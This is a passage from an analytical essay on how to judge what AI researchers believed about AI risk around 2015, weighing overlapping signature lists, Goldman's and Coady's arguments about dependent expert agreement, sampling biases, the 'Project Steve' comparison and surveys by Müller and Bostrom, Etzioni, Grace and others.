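The conference, the letter and Alexander's list overlap, so they are not three separate confirmations that AI researchers were worried. Russell, Legg and Shanahan appear in all three. Of the other seven living people on the list, Sutton has a biography in the Future of Life Institute's conference booklet, and Omohundro and Davison are among the letter's prominent signers. Only McAllester, Moravec, Hutter and Schmidhuber are new names, and of their entries only McAllester's supports the danger claim, so a reader who already knew about Russell and Legg would learn of one more worried researcher from the whole list.

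The conference and the letter overlap even more. At least 40 of the 86 prominent signers have biographies in the booklet. A draft of the letter circulated in San Juan, so some of them probably signed because they had been there.

Suppose that attending the conference doubled the odds that a researcher was worried, and that signing the letter also doubled them. If the starting probability was 10 per cent, attendance alone would raise it to 18 per cent. If attending and signing had nothing to do with each other, a reader could multiply the two ratios, and the probability for someone who did both would be 31 per cent. But if everyone at the conference signed regardless of their views, an attendee's signature would add no information, and the probability would stay at 18 per cent.

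### When agreement adds evidence

People wanted to know what AI researchers thought mainly to find out whether AI was dangerous, so it matters how each researcher formed an opinion. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it makes sense to side with the larger group.

His main counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers give an outsider no more reason to accept the guru's opinion than the guru alone does. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people is no better evidence than hearing it from one if all four got it uncritically from the same source.

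Goldman expressed this as likelihood ratios. The ratio for two people who agree is the first person's ratio multiplied by a second ratio. This second ratio is the chance that the second person agrees with the first if the claim is true, divided by the chance that they agree if it is false. In the invented example below, the first researcher has an 80 per cent chance of believing that AI is dangerous if it is, and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't, which gives a ratio of 2 for that researcher's opinion alone.

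| The second researcher | Chance of agreeing if AI is dangerous | Chance of agreeing if it isn't | Ratio for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the first | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Often follows the first, whatever the truth | 70% | 70% | 2 |
| Follows the first but catches some mistakes | 70% | 50% | 2.8 |
| Judges separately and equally well | 80% | 40% | 4 |

The researcher in the second row disagrees with the first 30 per cent of the time, whether or not the first is right. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". This researcher may look independent, but agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the first researcher is right than when the first is wrong.

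Goldman described two ways this can happen. The second person may have separate access to the facts, like another eyewitness or a scientist who runs a different experiment. Or they may check the first person's reasons for flaws and find no real ones.

In 2015 hardly anyone could judge the danger of superintelligence by experiment, because nobody had a superintelligent machine to test. The researchers listed on Slate Star Codex were also connected to one another. In his essay, Russell credits Omohundro and Bostrom with explaining the problem, and Schmidhuber's answer starts from Russell's concerns. Legg did his doctoral research on superintelligent machines under Hutter. Good and Turing, the two who had died, had worked together at Bletchley Park.

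They still seem to have added evidence in Goldman's second way, by examining the reasons rather than following blindly. Schmidhuber gave his own argument about competing machines, and Russell developed the problem of machine values in his own way. But ten people who check the same argument may all miss the same flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who test a danger by ten different methods. The sceptics' agreement has the same weakness, because Selman, Bengio, and Dietterich and Horvitz all relied on roughly the same argument about computational complexity.

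In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady disputed Goldman's reasoning. He accepted that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argued that dependent opinions sometimes add evidence and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. One point in Coady's favour is that people may choose their gurus well. If able students who could have worked with anyone choose the same professor, their choice is some evidence of the professor's judgement, even if they later repeat everything he says.

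The dispute is about whether AI is dangerous, which is a separate question from how many researchers are worried. A researcher who believes everything in Bostrom's book without thinking about it still counts as worried in a survey.

### Opinions that never reach a list

Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI who had been to San Juan and signed the letter, later surveyed machine learning researchers. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, Grace (2017) accepted that a good collection of quotations could show that worry about AI was "no longer a fringe view". But she had found it hard to tell from one how opinion was distributed, because she did not know how many names there were in total, how important they were, or what "publication biases" affected which opinions reached her. She shared the worry, so her criticism is hard to attribute to partisanship.

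AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives a hypothetical example of such a bias. Ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it. The others don't, because it falls outside their subject. Someone who collects predictions from the ten books will find only the five early ones, and may conclude that the experts agree.

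Opinions about danger can go unrecorded in the same way. A researcher who is alarmed by superintelligence has a reason to write an essay about it, while one who thinks the idea silly will usually write about something else. But in 2015 reporters were calling AI researchers for replies to Musk, which brought out sceptics who might otherwise have said nothing. The two biases run in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out.

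Grace tried to keep people's opinions from affecting who took part in her survey. Her invitation mentioned only "progress in the field" and offered money, so people learned only after agreeing to answer that she would ask about human extinction. Most of those she invited still didn't reply. She said she did not know what they thought, but she knew how many of them there were, whereas a compiler of quotations can't say how many people are missing. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues later did the same on a larger scale in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with people who had published in leading AI venues.

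### Believers who join and doubters who stay away

One of Alexander's readers had objected that people who believe in powerful AI are more likely to go into the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* examined this effect in predictions of human-level AI. Among the predictions MIRI had collected, the typical researcher on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's, expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the typical researcher elsewhere in AI. AGI researchers were a small group but had made 13 of the 41 statements since 2000, so averaging the statements would give a date too early to represent the field as a whole. AI Impacts acknowledged that AGI researchers might know more about the subject, in which case their earlier dates would not be a bias.

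Alexander replied that people who dismissed both insiders and outsiders could trust nobody. But a reader can give an opinion less weight without dismissing it, and how much less depends on the claim. For the claim about timing, a reader can reasonably add some years to the dates predicted by people who have staked their careers on AGI, such as Legg.

For the danger claim, the same process may work the other way. A student who is convinced that AI will destroy humanity has good reason to choose another career or to work for MIRI, so the field may lose the people with the highest estimates of the risk before they become professors. Those who remain have funding and reputations to protect. Goldman warned that a whole discipline can share such a bias, and cited a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against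 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. An AI researcher who calls AI dangerous is speaking against the field's interests, which makes the warning somewhat more credible than reassurance from the same person would be.

Some people enter AI because they expect it to be immensely powerful, and that belief encourages both great fears and great hopes. Nobody had measured which effect was stronger, so the objection is no reason to think that AI researchers as a group were too worried or not worried enough.

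### Fear of looking unserious

Fear of embarrassment could also have kept worried researchers off the lists. Davison began his remarks about superhuman AI by saying he risked "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". McAllester wrote that most academics in computer science "dismiss any talk of real success" in AI. These are only two people, and both spoke up anyway, but their remarks suggest that speaking could hurt a researcher's standing with colleagues.

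A modest deterrent to voicing worry in public can badly distort the picture of what a field believes. Suppose that 1,000 of 5,000 researchers are worried, but only one in 50 of them says so publicly, while one in 20 of the unworried majority speaks publicly. The public will hear from 20 worried researchers and 200 unworried ones, and will conclude that 9 per cent of the field is worried, when the true figure is 20 per cent. If a respectable conference and an open letter then make worried researchers as willing to speak as the others, the number who voice their worry publicly will rise from 20 to 50 without anyone having changed their mind. Some of the apparent shift in opinion around 2015 may have happened this way.

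Silence is a tempting explanation, though, because any minority can use it to claim hidden supporters. Russell was well placed to report that senior colleagues were privately worried, but people with much weaker cases have said the same about their colleagues.

### Scientists who doubt Darwin

In *Skepticism About Darwinian Evolution Grows* (2019), the Discovery Institute, which promotes the idea that an intelligent designer shaped living things, announced that more than 1,000 scientists had signed its statement of dissent. In it, Douglas Axe, a biologist who argues against Darwinian evolution, said that every scientist should be sceptical of Darwin's mechanism and that peer pressure kept most from admitting it.

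Discovery Institute's original advertisement, *A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism*, answered publicity for a television series, which had claimed the support of "virtually every reputable scientist in the world". Bruce Chapman, the institute's founder, had gathered the first 100 or so names in 2001. He used them much as Alexander used names 14 years later, to answer a sweeping claim about experts. But a claim about "virtually every" scientist can still be true if there are 100 exceptions, whereas Popular Science allowed for no exceptions when it described "genuine" AI researchers as unworried.

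The statement of dissent is as mild as FLI's letter. Signers say they are sceptical that random mutation and natural selection can explain the complexity of life, and they call for careful examination of the evidence. The Talk.Origins Archive, a website that defends evolution, says that even ardent evolutionists could sign this, since scientists are supposed to be sceptical and to examine evidence.

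The signers also include many people from other fields. Why Evolution Is True's *The Discovery Institute’s “Scientific Dissent from Darwinism” not so scientific* (2019) points out that a doctorate in engineering or computer science qualifies someone to sign. Chang's *Few Biologists but Many Evangelicals Sign Anti-Evolution Petition* (2006) reports that, according to the institute, only a quarter of the 514 people who had signed by then were biologists. Chang interviewed 20 signers and read the public statements of others, and found that many were evangelical Christians whose doubts had grown out of their faith.

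The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution, replied with a joke. It collected signatures for a strongly worded statement in favour of evolution, but only from scientists called Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban, in honour of the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. Branch explains in *Project Steve* that NCSE could easily have gathered thousands of signatures from scientists with any name, but did not want people to think that the longer list wins. He hoped reporters would ask opponents of evolution how many Steves they had.

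Listing only scientists named Steve is a joke, but it also works as a sampling rule. A scientist's first name has almost nothing to do with their view of evolution, so Steves should be fairly typical. In its *Project Steve Frequently Asked Questions*, NCSE estimates that about 1 per cent of Americans have a suitable name, and infers that the first 220 Steves represented at least 22,000 scientists. By February 2025 there were 1,500 Steves, who would represent 150,000 scientists by the same calculation.

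The multiplier is rough. About 1.6 per cent of American men have a suitable name but only 0.4 per cent of women, so Steves are more common in a profession with more men. If four scientists in five were men, 220 Steves would represent about 16,000 scientists. The method is also unreliable for small groups. FLI's list of prominent signers includes four Steves (Hawking, Omohundro, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stephen L. Reed), from which NCSE's method would estimate 400 prominent signers, but the list has 86.

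More importantly, the Steves volunteered, so their list can show that a great many scientists accept evolution, but not what share of scientists do. Science Meets Religion's *Does public opinion always agree with scientific fact?* overlooks this. It compares 683 Steves in fields close to evolution with 236 similarly qualified dissenters, divides the dissenters by 100 to allow for the restriction to Steves, and concludes that accepting scientists outnumber doubters by roughly 300 to one. That would follow only if both sides had recruited equally hard and their supporters were equally willing to sign. Recruiting effort can greatly change a list's length. Zimmer (2005), in *Now That's A Petition*, reported that an archaeologist, R. Joe Brandon, had taken four days to collect 7,733 scientists' signatures against teaching intelligent design, while the Discovery Institute had needed four years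 to get 400.

A random sample is better evidence of what a field believes than a chosen list. Pew Research Center's *An Elaboration of AAAS Scientists' Views* (2015) reports a survey of 3,748 American members of a large scientific society, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. In it, 98 per cent said that humans had evolved over time. The question differed slightly from the Discovery Institute's statement, which someone could sign while accepting evolution but doubting the usual account of its causes. Still, if 2 per cent of scientists reject evolution, a group of 100,000 would include about 2,000 who do, so a list of 1,000 names shows little about what scientists in general believe.

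The comparison shows that a long list need not represent a large share of a field, but it does not show that worried AI researchers were as marginal as scientists who reject evolution. Most of the Darwin dissenters worked outside biology, whereas Russell was warning about his own field. Biologists had also spent a century and a half testing evolution against fossils, anatomy and genes, so their agreement rests on many separate lines of evidence, as Goldman's argument requires. AI researchers had no comparable evidence about superintelligence, and many had first encountered the arguments in 2014. Even a perfect count of their opinions in 2015 would have given an outsider much weaker evidence about AI than Pew's figure gives about evolution.

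## What surveys of the period found

Between 2012 and 2016, AI researchers answered three polls about human-level AI or superintelligence. Most of the people invited to each poll did not reply. But unlike compilers of quotations, the pollsters asked prepared questions and knew how many people had not replied.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The earliest poll dates from 2012 and 2013. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in four groups and got 170 replies, a response rate of 31 per cent. They published a short version of the paper in 2014 and a longer one, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, in 2016.

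The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. It asked people to assume that such a machine would exist one day, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table shows the average answers in per cent.

| Group | Replies | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
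|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2012 | 72 of 111 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
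| All | 170 of 549 | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

Each figure is the average probability that respondents gave to an outcome, so the 18 per cent in the bottom row, which the Epoch Times put in its introduction, does not mean that 18 per cent of respondents chose the worst outcome. The average would also be 18 per cent if one respondent in ten had put the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent and the other nine had put it at 10. It therefore does not show whether many respondents were mildly worried or a few were extremely worried.

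The AGI group is the most problematic, because it supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that most AI researchers work on specialised tasks, while people who go to AGI conferences have chosen to work on general intelligence and may be inclined to think it is near. This group was also the most willing to fill in the questionnaire. Another problem is that about two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended Müller and Bostrom's own events. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the Oxford ones.

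Without the AGI group, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome falls from 18 per cent to about 12. For the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors together, it is about 7. Enthusiasm for AGI can't fully explain the higher estimates, since the people from Thessaloniki put the chance of catastrophe at 18 per cent even though they were often critical of grand claims about AI. Both conference groups had chosen to spend several days on large questions about what AI is or might become, which most AI researchers never do.

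Müller and Bostrom nevertheless used the figures for all respondents in their conclusion, writing that "the experts" put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent, although the figure among the most-cited authors was 21 per cent. In his World Economic Forum article of December 2014, Muehlhauser sensibly described only the most-cited authors' answers, but he presented the views of 29 people as what "AI scientists" expect. He also wrote that they expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI within a few decades, but their median (middle) answer gave only a 50 per cent chance of this happening within 30 years.

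Another difficulty is that 71 of the most-cited authors did not reply. The invitation said that Bostrom would use the results in a forthcoming book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so people who thought the subject silly had reason to decline. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to reply. Three did, and their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did. However, three people who replied only after being pressed are a poor guide to the 25 who still did not, and Müller and Bostrom compared only when the two groups expected human-level AI, not how much they feared it.

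### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Etzioni, who had signed FLI's letter, doubted that Müller and Bostrom's respondents represented the field. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for contributing to AI over many years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the survey had one question, which quoted Bostrom's definition and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41 per cent) replied.

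| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The survey of Fellows had a better sample of senior AI researchers than any Müller and Bostrom had. The Fellows were a single, clearly defined group, they had not been recruited at a conference about the future, and a larger share of them responded than of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Walsh lists Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig among those who took part.

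The survey's weakness was that its question asked for one date and gave Fellows no way to express uncertainty. A Fellow who saw a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2041 and a Fellow who saw no chance before 2500 would both have ticked "more than 25 years". Walsh noted that if "when do you think" means the date by which someone is 90 per cent sure, the answers look much like those in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but nobody knows how each Fellow read the question.

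Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". The Fellows had answered a question about dates, and he used their answers to draw a conclusion about danger. He combined those who said "more than 25 years" with those who said "never", which gave 92.5 per cent. He described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and then treated something beyond the horizon as no threat. That last step was Etzioni's own opinion, and no Fellow had endorsed it by answering the question.

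Ruth, the engineer who does not expect human-level AI for two centuries and thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, would have answered "more than 25 years". Stuart Russell, who thought AI might be catastrophic, gave that same answer. The poll therefore put people from opposite sides of the dispute in one category.

Other outlets added to the confusion. BioEdge presented the poll as the experts' answer to Bostrom's predictions, although the Fellows had not contradicted any prediction he had made. Nature World News (2016) cited the poll in support of scientists who doubted that AI would harm people, but reported only what the respondents had said about dates. MIT Technology Review seems to have softened Etzioni's headline at some point. When AI Impacts cited the article in 2019, its title was "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", which is still a claim about a threat.

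### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Russell had filled in the survey himself, and Etzioni had used his answer as evidence that experts saw no danger. Bostrom's answer would have been counted the same way, since he had written that the people in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that if a danger more than 25 years away did not count, people could ignore climate change too.

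They also remarked that Etzioni could just as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That headline would at least have been about the question the Fellows answered, but it would have been an overstatement too, because expecting something to happen is different from thinking that nothing could stop it.

Etzioni's defenders could say the dates were relevant because many people believed Bostrom thought superintelligence was imminent. Bostrom had denied this in his book, and Dafoe and Russell quoted the denial. The poll was useful evidence against anyone who did think it was imminent.

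Dafoe and Russell then cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, which had asked about danger. Of the 100 most-cited AI authors, 29 replied, and more than half of those gave a probability of at least 15 per cent to the two bad outcomes combined. This is more informative than the averages because it shows how many people held the view. At least 15 of the 100 saw a considerable chance of a bad result, even if none of the 71 who did not reply agreed. By comparison, Alexander's list had contained, on a generous count, three living researchers who supported the danger claim.

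The comparison makes the survey look a little better than it should. "On balance bad" might mean mass unemployment or a loss of privacy, and the most-cited authors had put more probability on that outcome than on catastrophe. Dafoe and Russell also wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited researchers, but they did not mention that only 29 had replied. According to FHI, they also compared the two surveys in more detail and found the results similar. That is plausible for the dates, the only subject the two surveys shared.

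Their reply also lists names. They wrote that Turing, Good, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky had all pointed to risks from AI, and that "even Oren Etzioni" had acknowledged the challenges. The list supports their narrow point that a person can warn of a long-term risk without thinking it imminent, though one clear example would have been enough. It adds almost no evidence of what AI researchers believed in 2016, because the first four men were dead by then and the fifth was the leading sceptic. Including Etzioni also shows that the standard for acknowledging the risk was too low to distinguish the two sides.

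Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted his apology. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that scientists should use data to assess statements about AI risk, and said his article had supplied such data. He did not answer the objection that his data were about something else, writing only that they differed on many details and that "time will tell".

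The magazine has also used two titles for Dafoe and Russell's article. The article justifies the title in which "we" are worried, but not the one cited by AI Impacts, in which "the experts" are.

### The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

Katja Grace, who had found quotations a poor guide to how opinion was distributed, ran a larger survey in 2016 with Dafoe and three others. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, and 352 (about 22 per cent) replied. The numbers come from a review on Slate Star Codex, in which Alexander disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the wording of the questions.

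Grace and others repeated Müller and Bostrom's question about outcomes but defined human-level AI more strictly, as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 8 per cent that Müller and Bostrom reported for the most-cited authors is closer to this than it looks, because it is an average, and a few very worried people can raise an average without moving the median. When Grace and others asked the question again in 2023, the answers had a median of 5 per cent and an average of 9.

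A figure of 5 per cent should not be taken too literally. People who rarely think in probabilities may write "5" when they mean "small", and AI Impacts conceded that the result might be "misuse of small probabilities". Extinction was also only an example of an extremely bad outcome, so a respondent might have been thinking of a permanent dictatorship that used obedient machines.

The main advantage of Grace's survey over Müller and Bostrom's was that its invitation was vague and offered payment, which made it hard for people to choose whether to take part based on their views about danger. Grace's *FAQ* describes the methods of the 2023 survey and says those of the other years were very similar. The team wrote to authors individually instead of letting a link circulate, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. They also tested the questions on volunteers, who said aloud what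 they thought each one meant.

Still, 1,282 people did not reply. The share of all researchers contacted who would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more could therefore be anywhere from about 11 per cent, if none of those people would have, to 89 per cent, if all of them would have. Both extremes are implausible, since most people who ignore surveys are just busy, but the response rate alone cannot rule them out. The vague invitation is the reason to think the true share was nearer the middle.

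Grace and her colleagues also showed some respondents Russell's version of the argument about badly specified goals and asked, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" Eleven per cent said it was not a real problem and 19 per cent said it was not an important one. Thirty-one per cent called it moderately important, 34 per cent very important, and 5 per cent among the most important problems in the field.

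Seventy per cent of respondents thought Russell had identified an important problem. But when asked how valuable it was to work on that problem now, compared with other problems in AI, 63 per cent said less valuable or much less valuable, 28 per cent said equally valuable, and 8 per cent said more valuable.

Alexander found this combination odd. He compared the researchers to people who agree that they ought to give most of their money to the poor and then don't. More charitable explanations are possible. Someone who expects human-level AI in 50 years may think the problem is important but will be easier to solve once people can see what the machines look like. Respondents may also have had a more ordinary problem in mind. Russell's argument ends with the old story of the genie who grants exactly what you ask for, which Dietterich and Horvitz had treated as a familiar engineering fault. A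 researcher could therefore call the problem very important while thinking of household robots.

Respondents were more doubtful about an intelligence explosion. The survey described an argument that if AI systems did most research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Half thought the argument was probably wrong, 29 per cent thought it was probably right, and the rest put the chance at about even. On a separate question, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level.

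### The answers and the five claims

No survey asked about the five claims in so many words. The table gives the closest question for each.

| Claim | Closest question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research | How much should society prioritise AI safety research, compared with now? (2016) | 47% more, 41% about the same, 11% less |
| Control | How valuable is it to work on Russell's problem today? (2016) | 36% at least as valuable as other AI problems, 41% less valuable, 22% much less |
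| Danger | How probable is an extremely bad outcome? | Median 5% (2016); average 8% among the most-cited authors (2013) |
| Takeover | None in these surveys | |
| Timing | When will there be a 50% chance of human-level AI? | Median 2050 among the most-cited authors (2013); 2061 or 2136 in 2016, depending on the wording |

Support for the research claim was as wide as the signatures had suggested. Alexander correctly concluded that anyone who said real AI researchers did not believe in safety research was "just empirically wrong". But the survey's definition of safety research included making machine learning easier to interpret and studying policies that would spread AI's benefits, and a researcher could want much more of both without thinking about superintelligence.

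A majority probably supported the control claim too, though this is an inference, because a person can accept the claim while ranking the problem below others. Only the 22 per cent who called the work much less valuable clearly leaned against it, and even some of them might have been happy for a few colleagues to do it. Alexander had found this agreement between LeCun, Horvitz and Russell in 2015, and the survey suggests that it extended well beyond the people he quoted.

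Whether researchers accepted the danger claim depends on what counts as a "substantial" chance. If 5 per cent is enough, about half of the respondents accepted it. There is a good case for counting 5 per cent as substantial, since an engineer who thought a bridge had that chance of collapsing would close it. But many of these respondents thought good outcomes much more likely, and would probably have told a reporter that they were optimistic.

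The best evidence on the takeover claim is much older, and suggests that researchers were split on it long before Bostrom wrote about it. Müller and Bostrom quote a poll from around 1972 in which Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, questioned 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs, about half called it "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial" and a few called it "overwhelming".

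The answers on timing were inconsistent. In 2016 Grace and her colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could do every occupation. They later gave the combined forecasts as 2061 for tasks and 2136 for occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. In early 2017 Walsh surveyed 200 authors from two general AI conferences, using Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, and got a median of 2061. That is 21 years later than the median for all of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, which supports his suspicion about the AGI group. These dates are useful only as a record of what people believed at the time. By the 2023 survey, the forecast for tasks had moved to 2047.

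The typical respondent thought AI would probably turn out well, gave disaster a chance of around one in twenty, approved of safety research and saw no hurry about the control problem. Neither Naam nor Alexander had quoted anyone with this combination of views. Ruth came close, but her estimate of one in ten thousand was 500 times lower than the median. Such researchers were easy to miss in 2015 because journalists had little reason to quote someone who was mostly optimistic and slightly afraid.

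### Later surveys and their missing replies

The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome changed little in later years. Grace and colleagues report that it was 2 per cent in a 2019 survey by another team and 5 per cent in their own surveys of 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15 per cent of those contacted. Views on safety research changed more. By 2023, the share who wanted society to give it a higher priority had risen to 70 per cent, and 54 per cent called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39 per cent in 2016. Most still did not think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems.

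The 2023 survey also shows how imprecise these estimates are. Asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, 47 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more. In a different group, asked about the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, 51 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more probable. The four-point difference could be due to chance, but the narrower question should have produced noticeably lower estimates, and it did not.

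Thomas Dietterich was invited to take the 2023 survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the point of view of an "AI-doomer". Dreyfus had declined Müller and Bostrom's survey a decade earlier for much the same reason. Writing with Horvitz in 2015, Dietterich had supported research on loss of control but thought the risk small. If many people with his views declined, the 2023 survey overstated how worried the field was.

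Grace replies to the charge that worried people flooded the survey by arguing that there cannot have been many of them. Only about 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95 per cent of those who answered one finished the survey. Her best evidence is that the median estimate was also 5 per cent among people who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines, and who had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about extinction. This is a good answer to the charge, but it is less helpful on people like Dietterich, who had thought about the subject for years and stayed out.

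In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) criticised Grace's surveys for treating researchers as forecasters and for coming from an organisation focused on existential risk. In June and July 2024 they had instead invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to answer an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation.

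Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answered the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion went further than the survey supported, as Etzioni's had in 2016. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance and thinks misinformation certain could easily name misinformation as the greatest worry, so the 3 per cent figure does not contradict Grace's results. It does show that existential risk was seldom the first thing on researchers' minds, which nobody could have learned from a questionnaire that mentioned it.

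Non-response is also a bigger problem here than in Grace's surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 replies, from about 4 per cent of the people invited. They paid nobody to take part, wrote only in English, and dropped about a fifth of the completed questionnaires because the respondents had not ticked a consent box.

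The newest poll, reported in November by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35 per cent chose a slower one and 39 per cent a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted that far in three years. But the two questions differ, and researchers who want a slowdown have an extra reason to answer a survey about one. Some may also want it to protect jobs or elections, so support for a slowdown does not necessarily show belief in catastrophic risk.

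## What the same researchers said in later years

Surveys are anonymous, so they can show how opinion changed across the field but not whether the people named in 2015 changed their views. In May 2023 many of those people had the chance to sign a much blunter text than FLI's, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. Signers agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make public how many experts took some of them seriously. People had tried to use FLI's 2015 letter to show the same thing, although the letter never mentioned extinction.

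The 2023 sentence contains no probability, so people could sign it without accepting the danger claim. Governments try to prevent nuclear war without assuming it is likely. The sentence also doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so people who fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could sign it, and so could people who expect a machine to seize power. But making this risk a "global priority" goes much further than the control claim. Ruth, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten thousand, could have signed the 2015 letter without hesitation but would probably have declined to sign the 2023 sentence.

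At least 28 of the 86 prominent signers of the letter from Russell and colleagues also signed the extinction statement. The number may be higher, because the CAIS page shows several hundred names and displays the rest only when a reader clicks a button. Five of the 28 worked at MIRI or at Bostrom's institute in 2015, so their signatures are unsurprising.

The 28 include Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had both played down the danger in January 2015. Either man may have changed his mind. Horvitz could also have signed without changing his mind, since he had told American public radio years earlier that even a small chance of such a disaster justified some effort.

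### Ten people from 2015

The table covers the later views of ten well-known people from the conference, the letter and the quotation lists. The recent views come mainly from *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release about FLI's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. LeCun's entry comes second-hand from *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who also compiled the May 2015 list.

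| Name | Place in the 2015 evidence | Extinction statement, 2023 | Position in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Conference, letter, Alexander's list | Signed | Signed the 2025 call; wants "adequate safety measures" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Letter | Signed | Signed the 2025 call |
| Yoshua Bengio | Letter; criticised "fear-mongering" | Signed | Signed the 2025 call; sees "significant risks" |
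| Yann LeCun | Letter, Naam's list | Not among the names displayed | Not worried, according to Alexander |
| Oren Etzioni | Letter, Naam's list | Not among the names displayed | – |
| Eric Horvitz | Letter; helped organise the conference | Signed | – |
| Shane Legg | Conference, letter, Alexander's list | Signed | Apparently had not signed the 2025 call by that November |
| Richard Sutton | Conference, Alexander's list | Not among the names displayed | – |
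| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Alexander's list | Not among the names displayed | – |
| Andrew Ng | Naam's list | Not among the names displayed | – |

A dash means the table includes no first-hand statement from those two years, though the person may still have made one. The ten people were chosen for their fame, so percentages calculated from them would be misleading.

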